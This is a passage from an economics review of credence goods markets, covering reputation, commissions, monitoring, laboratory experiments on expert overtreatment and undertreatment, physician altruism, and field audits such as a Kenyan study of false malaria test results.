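This version of the argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved her honesty. Without that assumption, she may get some work, but Wolitzky's notes show that her average payoff still approaches zero as she becomes more patient. The unravelling also occurs if the dishonest mechanic profits from replacing engines and plans ahead, rather than replacing them automatically.

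The customers' short horizons matter as much as the mechanic's long one, because each customer ignores the value to others of finding out whether the mechanic is honest. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. The owner of a fleet of vans, for example, might accept one bad repair to find a good garage. But a lasting relationship does not always prevent the loss. *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting* studies an agent who knows whether she can produce anything of value and wants the principal to keep trying her for as long as possible. Her concern for reputation can again be too strong, unless both sides coordinate on very inefficient behaviour.

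### When reputation helps

In most economic models, reputation improves conduct, as when a good cook works harder to distinguish herself from a bad one and diners benefit. In Ely and Välimäki's model, however, a mechanic does the wrong repair to distinguish herself. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the conditions that determine whether reputation improves or worsens conduct.

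The harm requires, first, that customers can stay away, because a mechanic without customers cannot show anyone how she behaves. Second, any behavior that attracts customers must sometimes look bad, as honest repairs do when several engines happen to fail in a row. Third, the expert must be able to make the bad signals rarer by serving her customers worse. Finally, there must be few experts who would do the right repair regardless of their reputation. In the example, customers always come if more than a third of mechanics are incorruptible in this way. They may still come if the share is smaller, but when both incorruptible and dishonest mechanics are rare, the incorruptible must far outnumber the dishonest for customers to come.

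Letting customers learn afterwards whether the repair was right solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. A gift can also solve it. If the mechanic can give each customer a little more than 5 along with the repair, the customer gains from coming even if she does a tune-up on every car. The first customer therefore comes, the gift shows that the mechanic is honest, and all later customers can trust her. But this works because the dishonest mechanic in the example never gives gifts. A dishonest mechanic who planned ahead might copy the gift and recover its cost from later customers.

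Reputation can also discipline an expert who everyone knows is selfish. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, summarise a model by Yuk-fai Fong, Ting Liu and Xiaoxuan Meng in which minor problems are not worth fixing, and the market collapses if the expert and her customers meet only once. If the expert keeps serving customers, trust can survive, with some loss of efficiency.

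For example, a serious repair might cost 70 and prevent a loss of 100, with α at 0.3, as in Liu's market. A minor repair still costs 20 but now prevents a loss of only 10. Customers can't tell the repairs apart. In a single visit, the expert would call every problem serious. A repair would then be worth only 37 to the average customer, which is less than a serious repair costs, so nobody would buy.

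Now suppose she expects many more customers and charges 100 for a serious repair. Only a customer who refuses the repair learns whether she lied, since an unrepaired minor problem costs him 10 and a serious one 100. If he finds that she lied, he tells the others and she loses all her future business. If she values each visit at 99% of the one before, a 9% refusal rate is enough to keep her honest. At 95%, almost half of customers must refuse, and below about 90% no refusal rate keeps her honest. As in Fong's single-visit market, some serious problems go unrepaired.

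Unlike the mechanic's reputation, this threat does not break down, because an honest expert never tells a customer with a minor problem that it is serious. Bad luck therefore cannot make her look like a liar. If her diagnoses were sometimes wrong, customers would occasionally punish her for honest mistakes.

Reputation can also make a less caring doctor act like a caring one. Pau Olivella and Luigi Siciliani's *Reputational concerns with altruistic providers* (2017) models doctors who differ in altruism and whose quality patients can observe. Suppose a caring doctor gives each patient an extra half hour, and a less caring colleague would lose 30 in earnings by doing the same. The colleague will give the extra time if a reputation for caring is worth 40 to her, but not if it is worth only 20, in which case patients can tell the two apart. Public reporting of quality raises the value of a good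 reputation and so encourages less caring doctors to imitate caring ones. Patients then receive better care but learn less about which doctors are altruistic.

That result depends on patients seeing the quality of care and valuing it correctly. They can tell whether a doctor spent half an hour with them, but not whether an operation was necessary. Customers may also reward experts for telling them what they wanted to hear. In California's market for vehicle emission inspections, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

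An expert with a good reputation may also lose one of her reasons to serve buyers well once they are certain of her. In a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson that Wolitzky describes, competent firms work hard to distinguish themselves from inept ones. After a long run of good results, customers are so sure of a firm that one bad result hardly changes their minds, so the firm can safely slacken. Customers foresee this, which makes a reputation for competence worthless from the start. Effort can last only if some doubt remains, for example because a garage might change hands without its customers noticing.

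### Disclosing bias and commissions

Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász (2008) showed that advice can get worse if a regulator requires an adviser to disclose her motives instead of waiting for her conduct to reveal them.

Suppose the investor's adviser prefers a share of stocks 30 points away from what is right for him. If he knows the direction, he can't believe anything she says, so he holds 50% in stocks and is typically wrong by 29 points (the root-mean-square error). If he doesn't know the direction, and she is equally likely to favour too many stocks or too few, she can usefully tell him "high" or "low". An adviser who favours too many says "high" whenever the right share is above 20%, and one who favours too few says it only when the right share is above 80%. The investor responds by holding 66% or 34%, and his typical error falls to 24 points. Because he doesn't know which way to correct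 her advice, she has less reason to exaggerate in anticipation of the correction. She benefits from his uncertainty too.

Disclosure helps if it distinguishes honest advisers from biased ones. Suppose half of advisers want what is right for the investor and the rest want to sell him as many stocks as possible. Without disclosure, he never puts more than 59% in stocks, even when an honest adviser knows he should, and his typical error is 24 points. With disclosure, he follows the honest advisers exactly and ignores the others, and his typical error falls to 20 points. Most credence goods resemble this case, since buyers already know which way a biased expert leans. But a regulator can make an adviser publish her commissions more easily than her β.

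Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied what commissions do to advice when the adviser also cares whether the product suits the customer. Suppose there are two products, and having the right one is worth 100 more to the customer than having the wrong one. The adviser gives his benefit a weight of β = 0.2. If both producers pay the same commission, she recommends whichever product is more likely to suit him. If the first pays 8 more, she recommends it whenever the chance that it suits him is above

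0.5 − 8 / (2 × 0.2 × 100) = 0.3.

A selfish adviser would recommend it to everyone. The same formula describes any adviser whose recommendations producers can pay for, whether a broker or a chatbot.

But equal commissions are not always best. If the first product costs 10 less to supply, total surplus is highest when she recommends it whenever the chance is above 0.45, which requires a commission gap of 2. Producers with lower costs can afford to pay more, so commissions can steer an adviser towards products that are cheaper to supply. In their 2012 work on competition through commissions, Inderst and Ottaviani show that disclosure rules and caps can weaken this useful influence along with the harmful one.

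They also distinguish wary customers from naive ones. Wary customers expect a commission to bias the advice and won't pay much for a product they doubt. A commission can still benefit them by giving the adviser a reason to find out which product suits them. Naive customers take the advice at face value, so producers can charge them high prices and use part of the money to pay the adviser. Disclosing or banning commissions protects naive customers, but a ban may also leave advisers with too little reason to investigate. The case for intervention therefore depends on how many customers already suspect the adviser's motives.

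### Diagnoses that are only partly credible

Another way to make advice believable is to stop the expert from falsifying it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) study institutions that publish information to persuade, but whose superiors may press them to change the results. To persuade anyone, such an institution must be able to deliver bad news as well as good. Hu and Lei apply this idea to credence goods. Their expert posts prices and announces a diagnostic test. With probability χ, which they call her credibility, she must report the result truthfully, perhaps because someone is monitoring her. Otherwise she can report whatever she likes. The client doesn't know whether she had to report truthfully, but he sees which treatment he gets and can choose any on the price list.

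In Liu's figures, a minor repair costs 20 and prevents a loss of 40, while a major repair costs 70 and prevents a loss of 100. The probability that a problem is serious, α, is 0.3. A fully credible expert could charge 40 and 100, diagnose every car correctly and keep the whole average surplus of 23. Without credibility, she can do no better than equal mark-ups, so she charges 40 and 90 and earns 20 from each client. In the best equilibrium for the client, she diagnoses honestly and the client gains 3 on average.

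The outcome changes when χ passes

[50 − α × 60] / [(1 − α) × 50] = 0.914,

where 50 is the difference between the two costs and 60 the difference between the two losses. Above this level, she abandons equal mark-ups. At χ = 0.95, she charges 40 and 93.7 and calls every problem serious when nobody is monitoring her. A client who hears that his problem is serious still believes it with probability 0.90, which makes the repair worth exactly 93.7 to him. She earns 21.25 and he gains nothing.

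| Credibility | Prices | Expert's profit | Client's gain (at most) | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.914 | 40 and 90 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Just above 0.914 | 40 and 90 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 40 and 93.7 | 21.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 40 and 100 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Monitoring therefore never helps the client while the expert sets her own prices, and near the threshold it can turn an honest market into one with overtreatment. The first row shows only the best of several equilibria below the threshold, and in others the client also gains nothing. When serious problems are common (α above 0.83 in this example), the threshold is zero and any amount of credibility benefits only the expert.

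The client cares only how likely the expert's report is to be true, so a conscience would affect his belief in the same way as a monitor. But Hu and Lei's expert sets her prices before she learns whether she will have to be truthful, so the client can't infer this from them. A conscientious expert already knows her own type when she sets her prices, and in Liu's model she may use them to signal it.

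If a regulator sets the prices, monitoring still does not raise the client's maximum equilibrium gain, and well-meant price cuts can hurt him. At prices of 35 and 85, the mark-ups are equal, and an honest diagnosis gives the client an average gain of 8. If the regulator cuts the lower price to 34, the expert earns slightly more from the expensive repair than from the cheap one, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The client's gain then falls to at most 3.6.

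## Laboratory experiments with human experts

Equal mark-ups keep an expert honest only if she chooses the right treatment when she has nothing to gain from the wrong one. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory because they assign the buyers' problems and can count every wrong treatment.

In a 2011 experiment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 students trade for 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four buyers. Each round, an expert posted two whole-number prices between 1 and 11, and a buyer decided whether to trade. The buyer's problem was serious with probability α = 0.5. A cure was worth 10 points to him, and the cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and the expensive one 6. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. All participants knew these figures. After each round, buyers learned what they had earned but not which treatment they had needed, although a buyer whose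 treatment failed could work it out.

The experiment had 16 versions, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Under reputation, buyers could recognise experts they had met before but could not see how those experts had treated other buyers. Under competition, each buyer chose among four experts instead of meeting one at random.

If everyone is selfish, a market with neither liability nor verifiability should collapse. The expert would always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, so a buyer would pay at most 3. That would leave the expert with 1 point, less than she gets for not trading. Under liability, she should charge 8 for any cure. Under verifiability, she should charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, which gives her the same mark-up on both. In either case, every buyer should trade and get the right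 treatment.

### Liability worked and verifiability did not

The table shows the results when buyers met one anonymous expert at a time.

| | Neither protection | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of serious problems | 53% | – | 60% | – |
| Overtreatment of minor problems | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
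| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | – | – |
| Buyer's average earnings | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

The theory that assumes selfishness was largely accurate under liability alone, where over 80% of accepted offers had the predicted top price of 8. Without either protection, experts behaved better than this theory implies. They overcharged almost as often as predicted, but they cured nearly half of the serious problems they treated, and 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

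Under verifiability, outcomes were much worse than the theory predicted. Only about 4% of offers had equal mark-ups, while about 95% had a larger mark-up on the cheap treatment. The most common prices, 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, look fair because an honest expert and her customer each earn 4 on a minor problem and 2 on a serious one. But the expert can also earn 4 on a serious problem by giving the cheap treatment, and 39% of experts gave the cheap treatment every time.

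Buyers could have predicted this, because they knew the expert's costs, which real buyers seldom do, and could have worked out her incentives from her prices. Half of them still went to an expert, and they earned less on average than the 1.6 points they would have got by staying away. They learned mostly from bad experiences. After a sufficient treatment, 57% went to an expert again, compared with only 32% after undertreatment.

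Reputation and competition changed these results more when buyers could verify the treatment.

| | Neither protection: trade | Undertreatment | Gains achieved | Verifiability: trade | Undertreatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous expert | 45% | 53% | 18% | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% | 88% | 53% | 34% |
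| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% | 93% | 36% | 46% |

When buyers had neither protection, reputation made them more trusting but did not reduce undertreatment. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but the average buyer earned only 0.75. Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and brought in more buyers, but experts treated them no better. Theory that assumes selfish behavior had predicted this, because an expert with several customers can profit by setting a price low enough to attract buyers who expect undertreatment.

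In the second table, verifiability didn't help buyers who met one expert at a time. Where buyers could compare experts and recognise them, the market achieved 46% of the possible gains with verifiability and 14% without it. Liability still did far better, at 96%. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's conclusion that verifiability is of practically no help therefore seems too broad.

### Finding out what experts want

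Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, argue that verifiability fails because experts differ in what they want for their customers. To find out what each expert wanted, they had a computer set the prices instead of the experts. The higher price was always 8, and the lower one varied between 3 and 7. Buyers could verify the treatment.

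The most informative prices are 4 and 8. At these prices, the expert earns 2 whatever she does, so her choice shows only what she wants for the buyer.

| Buyer's problem | Treatment | Expert earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Cheap | 2 | 6 |
| Minor | Expensive | 2 | 2 |
| Serious | Expensive | 2 | 2 |
| Serious | Cheap | 2 | −4 |

An expert who wants the buyer to do well gives the right treatment each time. One who dislikes inequality always gives the expensive treatment, because then she and the buyer each earn 2 points. A spiteful expert always gives the wrong one. Changing the lower price then shows whether an expert will give up points to act on her motive. At prices of 5 and 8, for example, the cheap treatment earns her 1 point more than the expensive one.

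Of the 64 students who played experts, 56 behaved consistently in the last 12 rounds. Three of those had too few customers to classify, which left 53.

| What the expert wants | Choice at 4 and 8 | Will give up money for it | Only if it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest total gain | Right treatment | 13 | 13 |
| Equal earnings | Always expensive | 10 | 3 |
| A worse result for the buyer | Always wrong | 0 | 3 |
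| Unequal earnings | Always cheap | 0 | 2 |
| Only her own money | Either | – | 9 |

The standard model assumes an expert who follows the money but helps the buyer when it costs her nothing. Only 13 of the 53, about a quarter, fit this description. (The proportions that Erharter used came from an early draft of this research and differ slightly.)

Many of the students playing experts wanted to help buyers, but few would give up much money to do so. At prices of 5 and 8, undertreating a serious problem earned the expert 1 extra point and cost the buyer 7, so an expert with an altruism weight β above 1/7 (about 0.14) would refrain. Experts undertreated about three quarters of the serious problems at those prices, compared with 10% to 24% at prices of 4 and 8, where undertreating earned them nothing extra.

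These preferences explain why both predictions failed. Without protection, a selfish expert already treats the buyer as badly as she can, so spite cannot make the outcome worse for him and any goodwill improves it. When mark-ups are equal, goodwill cannot help the buyer because a selfish expert already does what is best for him, but an expert who resents his gain can hurt him without losing anything herself. Under liability with a single price, spite changes little, because the expert would lose 4 points by providing an unnecessary expensive treatment, which would not hurt the buyer.

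This explanation fits some equal mark-ups better than others. At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns less than a customer with a minor problem unless she overtreats him. Experts overtreated 33% and 53% of minor problems at those prices in the two versions of the test. But theory had predicted that experts would charge 6 and 10, and at those prices an expert who dislikes inequality would treat everyone correctly. If she treats a minor problem correctly, she and the customer both earn 4, and any wrong treatment puts her further ahead. Only the three spiteful experts and the two who preferred unequal earnings would have a reason to mistreat anyone. Preferences therefore don't fully explain why the 2011 experts avoided 6 and 10. They may have expected buyers to reject an offer that left buyers only 0.4 points better off on average than staying away.

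Competition makes the problem worse because it pushes equal-mark-up prices down towards 3 and 7. At those prices, the expert earns 1 and a customer with a minor problem earns 7. In the 2011 experiment, overtreatment under verifiability rose from 5% to 13% when experts competed. Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing also predict that experts made poor by competition will provide worse service, though in their model the expert never wants to hurt the customer.

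Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that institutions should work for experts with very different motives, as liability does, and that where liability is impossible, employers should try to hire experts who care about their customers. They suggest looking for volunteer work on an applicant's CV, because volunteering should take less effort for a caring person. As with other forms of signalling, a selfish applicant will volunteer too if the job is valuable enough. Customers may also need employers to select caring experts, because these experts did not earn more in the market. Experts who gave up money to maximise the total gain earned 2.37 points per customer, those who gave it up for equality earned 2.22, and the others earned 2.48.

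### How much medical students value a patient's health

Health economists use a simpler experiment with no buyers and no prices to set. A medical student plays a doctor and chooses how much care to give a series of patients. Each choice determines the student's pay and the patient's benefit. The experimenters convert that benefit into money for real patients outside the laboratory.

Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour*, introduced this design to compare fee-for-service, which pays doctors for each service, with capitation, which pays them a fixed sum for each patient. Students gave significantly more care under fee-for-service, but the benefit to patients also had a considerable influence on how much care students gave. Patients who needed a lot of care did better under fee-for-service and those who needed little did better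 under capitation, so a payer who must choose one system for everybody has to decide which group will be served badly.

Geir Godager and Daniel Wiesen used the same data to estimate β for each student. Galizzi, Godager and colleagues (2023), in *Economics of Healthcare Provider Altruism*, report the results of that 2013 study:

| Weight on the patient's benefit | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Less than on own profit (β below 1) | 26% |
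| About equal (β near 1) | 29% |
| More than on own profit (β above 1) | 44% |

Almost every student gave the patient some weight. But the spread in these weights is a problem for the contracts in Ellis and McGuire's model, which assumes that β lies between zero and one. In the example used earlier, a doctor supplies 10 − 2s/β units of care, where s is the share of the cost her hospital bears, and the efficient amount is 8. If β is 2, she supplies 9 units even when the hospital bears the whole cost. To bring her down to 8, the payer would have to charge the hospital twice what the care cost.

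These weights are also far higher than those in the market experiment, where most students would not give up 1 point to save a buyer 7. The subject pool may explain some of the gap, since medical students differed considerably from other students in their concern for patients in another study with the same design. Generosity depends on the beneficiary too. Galizzi and colleagues also discuss nursing students in Kenya, South Africa and Thailand, who gave away about 30% of a sum of money on average but were more generous to patients and poor people than to fellow students. The buyers in the market experiment were fellow students who had chosen to trade. An expert's β may therefore be specific to one kind of customer and one setting, and a payer who measures it in one setting cannot assume that it holds in another.

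Estimates of β also depend on how economists interpret the choices. Two studies used the same experiment, in which participants competed for patients. One assumed that competition could change how random people's choices were, and found about the same level of altruism as in an experiment without competition. The other assumed that participants chose their best response to one another, and concluded that competition tended to reduce altruism. When a doctor gives less care than before, her choices alone do not show whether she has become less altruistic or is choosing less carefully.

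A study of 202 Chinese medical students tested whether concern for patients extends to their finances. The researchers separated the patient's health from the money the patient had left to spend, and students gave weight to both. The result is relevant to models in which a conscientious expert wants to solve the buyer's problem but does not care how much the buyer pays. If doctors resemble these students, concern for patients should to some extent restrain overcharging and expensive overtreatment as well as undertreatment.

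### Pay that only a committed expert accepts

The experiments so far assigned people to the role of expert. In real markets people choose their jobs, and a payer may be able to use the contract to attract more altruistic experts. A 2022 laboratory experiment tested this idea with participants who worked on real tasks. They could join a "mission firm", which served customers of a credence good, or take a job at an ordinary firm. The experimenters varied whether the mission firm paid its experts by fee-for-service, capitation or salary, and kept the job at the ordinary firm the same.

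Suppose the ordinary firm pays 100, and an expert's work at the mission firm is worth 60 to its customers. Under fee-for-service, a busy expert can earn 120 at the mission firm, so even a selfish one will join. If the firm pays a salary of 85 instead, she will join only if β × 60 is at least 15, so β must be at least 0.25. Less committed experts will choose to work elsewhere, so the firm does not need to measure anyone's β.

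The model behind the experiment predicts that capitation and salaries, which limit what an expert can earn, will attract fewer experts but keep the most motivated, and that customers will do better as a result. The experiment showed this trade-off between the number of experts and customers' outcomes.

This screening is simpler than the menus of Jack and Erharter because the firm offers one contract and relies on the alternative job to attract everyone else. It also avoids paying caring experts an information rent. However, it creates a shortage of experts, which a hospital in a poor district may be unable to cope with, and customers who cannot find an expert do not benefit from the commitment of those who stayed.

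Outside the laboratory, a pay limit could drive away skilled experts as well as selfish ones. Everyone in the experiment had the same alternative, but a brilliant surgeon has better offers than a mediocre one. A salary of 85 might therefore keep a mediocre surgeon with a β of zero and lose a brilliant one with a β of 0.3. A hospital that switched to salaries would also struggle to tell whether patients did better because different doctors had joined or because doctors no longer earned extra from unnecessary treatment.

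Some evidence supports the idea that caring people accept lower pay. Arthur Attema and colleagues estimated the altruism of 733 German medical students in 2021. According to Galizzi and colleagues, the more altruistic students expected lower incomes. Altruism was highest among first-year students, lower among those further into their studies and higher again in the final year, when students help in clinics. If training changes β in this way, a medical school that selects caring applicants may not get equally caring doctors. But the study compared different students at each stage, so the first-year students may have been a more altruistic group to begin with.

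### Safeguards that convey distrust

Liability, monitoring and quotas all restrict the expert, and so far the only drawback of a restriction has been its effect on her incentives. Erharter summarises work by some economists who argue that incentives can also crowd out the altruism or interest in the work that already made people behave well.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported a related experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received 2 points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum contribution or leave the agent free to choose any amount.

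A selfish agent gives the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum. Yet when principals could set a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. When the available minimum was 5, the averages were about 25 and 12. Imposing a minimum of 20 made little difference to the average, because it forced selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the others withheld. Most principals who could set only a low minimum chose not to impose it.

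No fixed β can produce this result. A minimum of 10 only removes the option of giving less than 10, so an agent who wanted to give 30 should still give 30. Her concern for the principal must depend on what the principal did. Falk and Kosfeld confirmed this with a version in which the experimenters imposed the minimum instead of the principal, and agents no longer reacted badly to it.

In *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs of Incentive Schemes* (2007), Dirk Sliwka attributes the reaction to what agents learn about other people. Some agents are always selfish, some are always fair, and the rest are conformists, who do what they think most people do. If the principal knows how common fairness is, agents can infer it from whether the principal trusts or controls them. Suppose that 30% of agents give as little as they can, 30% always give 40 points, and 40% are conformists.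 The average contribution is 28 points if the principal's trust persuades the conformists that fairness is normal, but 19 if the principal imposes a minimum of 10 and this persuades them that selfishness is normal.

In *Pride and Prejudice* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson argue that agents make less effort when controlled because of what they learn about the principal. People want others to think well of them, especially people they respect. Selfish principals tend to expect selfishness in others, so a principal who imposes control looks selfish. The agent then cares less about her good opinion and makes less effort to earn it.

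The two explanations differ on when a patient does harm by asking his surgeon to justify an operation. In Sliwka's model, the request does harm only if the surgeon thinks the patient knows how surgeons usually behave, and most patients know very little about that. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model, it can do harm even if the patient knows nothing about other surgeons, because it affects what the surgeon thinks of him.

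Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but the principal usually lost no more from them than he gained from the selfish agents. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found smaller hidden costs when control seemed legitimate, for example because it protected something the principal already owned or was not aimed at one particular agent.

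These findings support general rules over personal demands. In the 2011 market experiment, the experimenters imposed liability on every expert, so no expert could take it as a sign of what a buyer thought of her, and the share of possible gains achieved rose from 18% to 84%. A warranty law or professional code is similarly impersonal. A buyer who insists on his own safeguards is more likely to offend an expert who would have treated him well, though the later experiments suggest he will usually gain more than he loses.

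### Students, professionals and small stakes

Laboratory experimenters know what each buyer needed and can change one incentive while holding the rest constant. Medical records seldom show whether a patient needed an operation, and fees, patients and doctors all vary together. But experimenters get this control by leaving out conditions that shape real markets. Experts in the market experiments set their own prices or received them from a computer, always diagnosed correctly and dealt with buyers who paid for themselves. Experts who set their own prices overtreated little. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider overtreatment the larger problem in medicine, where others often set the fees, diagnoses are uncertain and insurers pay.

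Professional training can change behaviour in either direction. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which car mechanics supplied significantly more unnecessary services than other participants did, possibly because they applied rules of thumb from their training. In one study that Galizzi and colleagues review, practising physicians, medical students and other students reacted to fee-for-service and capitation in similar ways, but the physicians showed the most concern for patients. In another study they review, 99 Chinese physicians were about as altruistic as Chinese and German medical students. Experiments with medical students may therefore indicate how doctors respond to payment, but there is less reason to use ordinary students to predict how mechanics behave.

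The stakes were also small. Participants in the 2011 market experiment earned about 14 euros for an hour and a half, so an expert who never cheated gave up a few euros. A surgeon paid by the operation may give up far more. People in experiments also know that researchers will see their choices. In dictator games, small changes to the options, such as letting the dictator take money as well as give it, affect how generous people are.

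The most direct way to test whether laboratory behaviour predicts behaviour at work is to compare the same people in both settings. Among 71 health workers in Tanzania, those who were more generous in a dictator game also provided better care in their normal jobs. Galizzi and colleagues note that few studies have made this comparison in health care, and that the wider evidence on whether such games predict behaviour outside the laboratory is mixed.

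## Field evidence on providers' motives

Outside the laboratory, researchers can control what a customer needs by running an undercover audit. They train a customer whose problem they already know, send the customer to real experts, and compare what the experts recommend and charge with what the customer needs.

### Undercover audits

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review audits of several markets, and most of the audits found a lot of fraud. In a 2013 study of taxi rides by Balafoutas and colleagues, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% asked for more than the correct fare for the distance they had driven. When undercover customers took cars to garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Auditors in India asked agents for advice on life insurance, and as few as 5% of the recommendations were suitable. The agents commonly favoured products that paid them higher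 commissions. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues found a similar preference when they sent undercover clients to financial advisers in 2012.

An audit measures conduct, and several motives can produce the same conduct. In the Swiss dental audit by Gottschalk and colleagues, a dentist who recommended unnecessary treatment may have wanted the money, misread an X-ray or believed in treating early. Dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to have low socio-economic status. The dentists may have cared less about these patients or expected them to ask fewer questions.

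Insurance makes motives even harder to infer. In Austria, Kerschbamer and colleagues told some computer repair shops that an insurer would pay the bill. The fraud they found was mostly billing for too many hours, with some unnecessary replacement of parts. A selfish repairer may cheat an insured customer more because the customer has less reason to object, but a repairer with some concern for the customer may do the same. If her β is 0.3, she will refuse a gain of 15 that costs the customer 65. Once an insurer pays the 65, the customer loses nothing, so her concern for him no longer stops her.

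In a field experiment on computer repairs in Germany, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested whether better-informed customers fare better. Some of their undercover customers looked up the fault online and told the shop what they believed was wrong. A correct self-diagnosis did not lower the price, and an incorrect one more than doubled it. Reviews were more useful, because shops with good ratings charged less, at least when the review site considered those ratings reliable.

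A correct diagnosis saved the customer nothing, perhaps because a customer who knows which part has failed still can't check how long the repair took. If his diagnosis is wrong, the shop can sell him the useless repair he asked for. A selfish shop will do this, but so will one that simply does what its customers request.

### Malaria tests in Kenya

Linking providers' conduct to their motives requires a separate measure of what each provider wants. *Provider Altruism and Medical Fraud* (Gertler and Kwan, 2026) reports such a measure for private providers in Kenya. Trained actors visited clinics as walk-in patients, all presenting the same symptoms of acute malaria. None of them had malaria, so any positive result from a clinic was false. A high-quality laboratory tested the actors before and after 22 days of visits, according to *Can we improve quality of care in private health sectors?*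 (Kwan, 2020), a thesis that appears to describe the same fieldwork.

Providers ordered a malaria test in 81% of visits and reported a positive result in 30% of the visits with a test. Accuracy studies of the same tests find false positive rates of only about 3–5%. In Kwan's figures, 18% of 122 rapid tests and 33% of 192 microscope tests were positive.

A positive result helps providers sell drugs. Kwan reports that 55 of the 84 actors with a false positive result received or were told to buy the standard antimalarial, compared with 58 of the 287 others. However, about half of the actors who received or were told to buy the drug had no positive result, and some of their providers may have prescribed it as a precaution.

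The researchers measured altruism with a version of the dictator game. Each provider made 19 decisions about how to divide 1,000 shillings, roughly 10 dollars, with a patient. One patient was real and four were imaginary, including a malaria patient and a poor malaria patient. Each shilling the provider gave up was worth between one and five shillings to the patient, depending on the decision. A lottery selected a decision for payment, so generosity could cost the provider money.

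From these choices, Kwan estimated the weight w that each provider put on his own payoff, from zero for a perfect altruist to one for a purely selfish person. When provider and patient have equal payoffs, this corresponds to

β = (1 − w) / w.

A provider with a w of 0.5 has a β of 1, and one with a w of 0.8 has a β of 0.25. Of the 300 providers whose choices Kwan could check, 248 made choices that were perfectly consistent with stable preferences, and the rest came close. On average, providers allotted 54% of the budget to the patient.

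Altruism did not affect whether a provider ordered a test. But among those who did, Gertler and Kwan found that the most profit-motivated quarter reported 16 percentage points more false positives than the others and sold 20 points more antimalarials. *The Essential Role of Altruism in Medical Decision Making*, an earlier paper on the study, shows that purely profit-motivated providers reported 30 points more false positives than those at the altruistic end of the scale. They also sold more drugs to patients with a positive result, so the false positives explain only part of their extra sales.

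If both groups saw patients at the same rate, the 16-point gap implies false positive rates of about 42% for the most profit-motivated quarter of providers and 26% for everyone else. Replacing that quarter with providers who behaved like the rest would therefore have lowered the overall rate only from 30% to about 26%. The larger gap between the two ends of the scale suggests that many providers in the middle also misreport.

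Incompetence might explain some of the errors. Providers in 98% of the malaria visits knew to order a test, but their clinics may not have been able to read a slide. Kwan argues that an unskilled technician would miss parasites that are present, whereas these clinics reported parasites that were not there. The argument is not conclusive, because a technician might also mistake a speck of stain for a parasite. Rapid tests require less judgement, but according to Kenya's official guidance, they also gave many false positives.

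Other details are harder to attribute to poor skills. A few actors received positive microscope results during power cuts, when nobody could have used the microscope. Gertler and Kwan found that providers selectively concealed the test evidence from patients, which an honest but clumsy technician would have no reason to do. For poor skills to explain the findings, they would also have to be more common among providers who kept more money in a game.

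The correlation does not prove that altruism, as a fixed trait, caused the honesty. A provider whose clinic is short of money might both keep more of the 1,000 shillings and sell more drugs. In the theory of Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing, his β would be low because he is poor.

Kwan's thesis gives more direct evidence that these preferences can change. The clinics were part of a randomised trial of a programme to improve private health care, and providers played the game near its end. Providers at clinics in the programme gave patients about 47% of the budget, compared with 56% at the other clinics. Either the programme made providers less generous or it changed who worked at the clinics.

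The programme also reduced the share of visits with correct care by 7.7 percentage points, from 63.6%, across the four conditions the actors presented. Kwan found the reduction concentrated among the least altruistic providers, though the estimates are imprecise. The least altruistic fifth of providers at clinics in the programme charged 121% more than their counterparts at other clinics. Because the programme may have influenced who counted as least altruistic, these comparisons don't show how it affected providers who were already selfish before it began.

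Generosity in the game did not always carry over to the clinic. In the game, providers gave poor malaria patients 13% more of the budget than other malaria patients. But in clinic visits, actors who presented themselves as poor were 15 percentage points less likely to get a microscope test. They also received fewer unnecessary medicines. A provider who wants to help a poor patient may still not offer a test the patient probably can't afford. In one visit for a different complaint, a provider insisted on giving the actor 500 shillings to pay for a test at another clinic.

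### Estimating altruism from payment records

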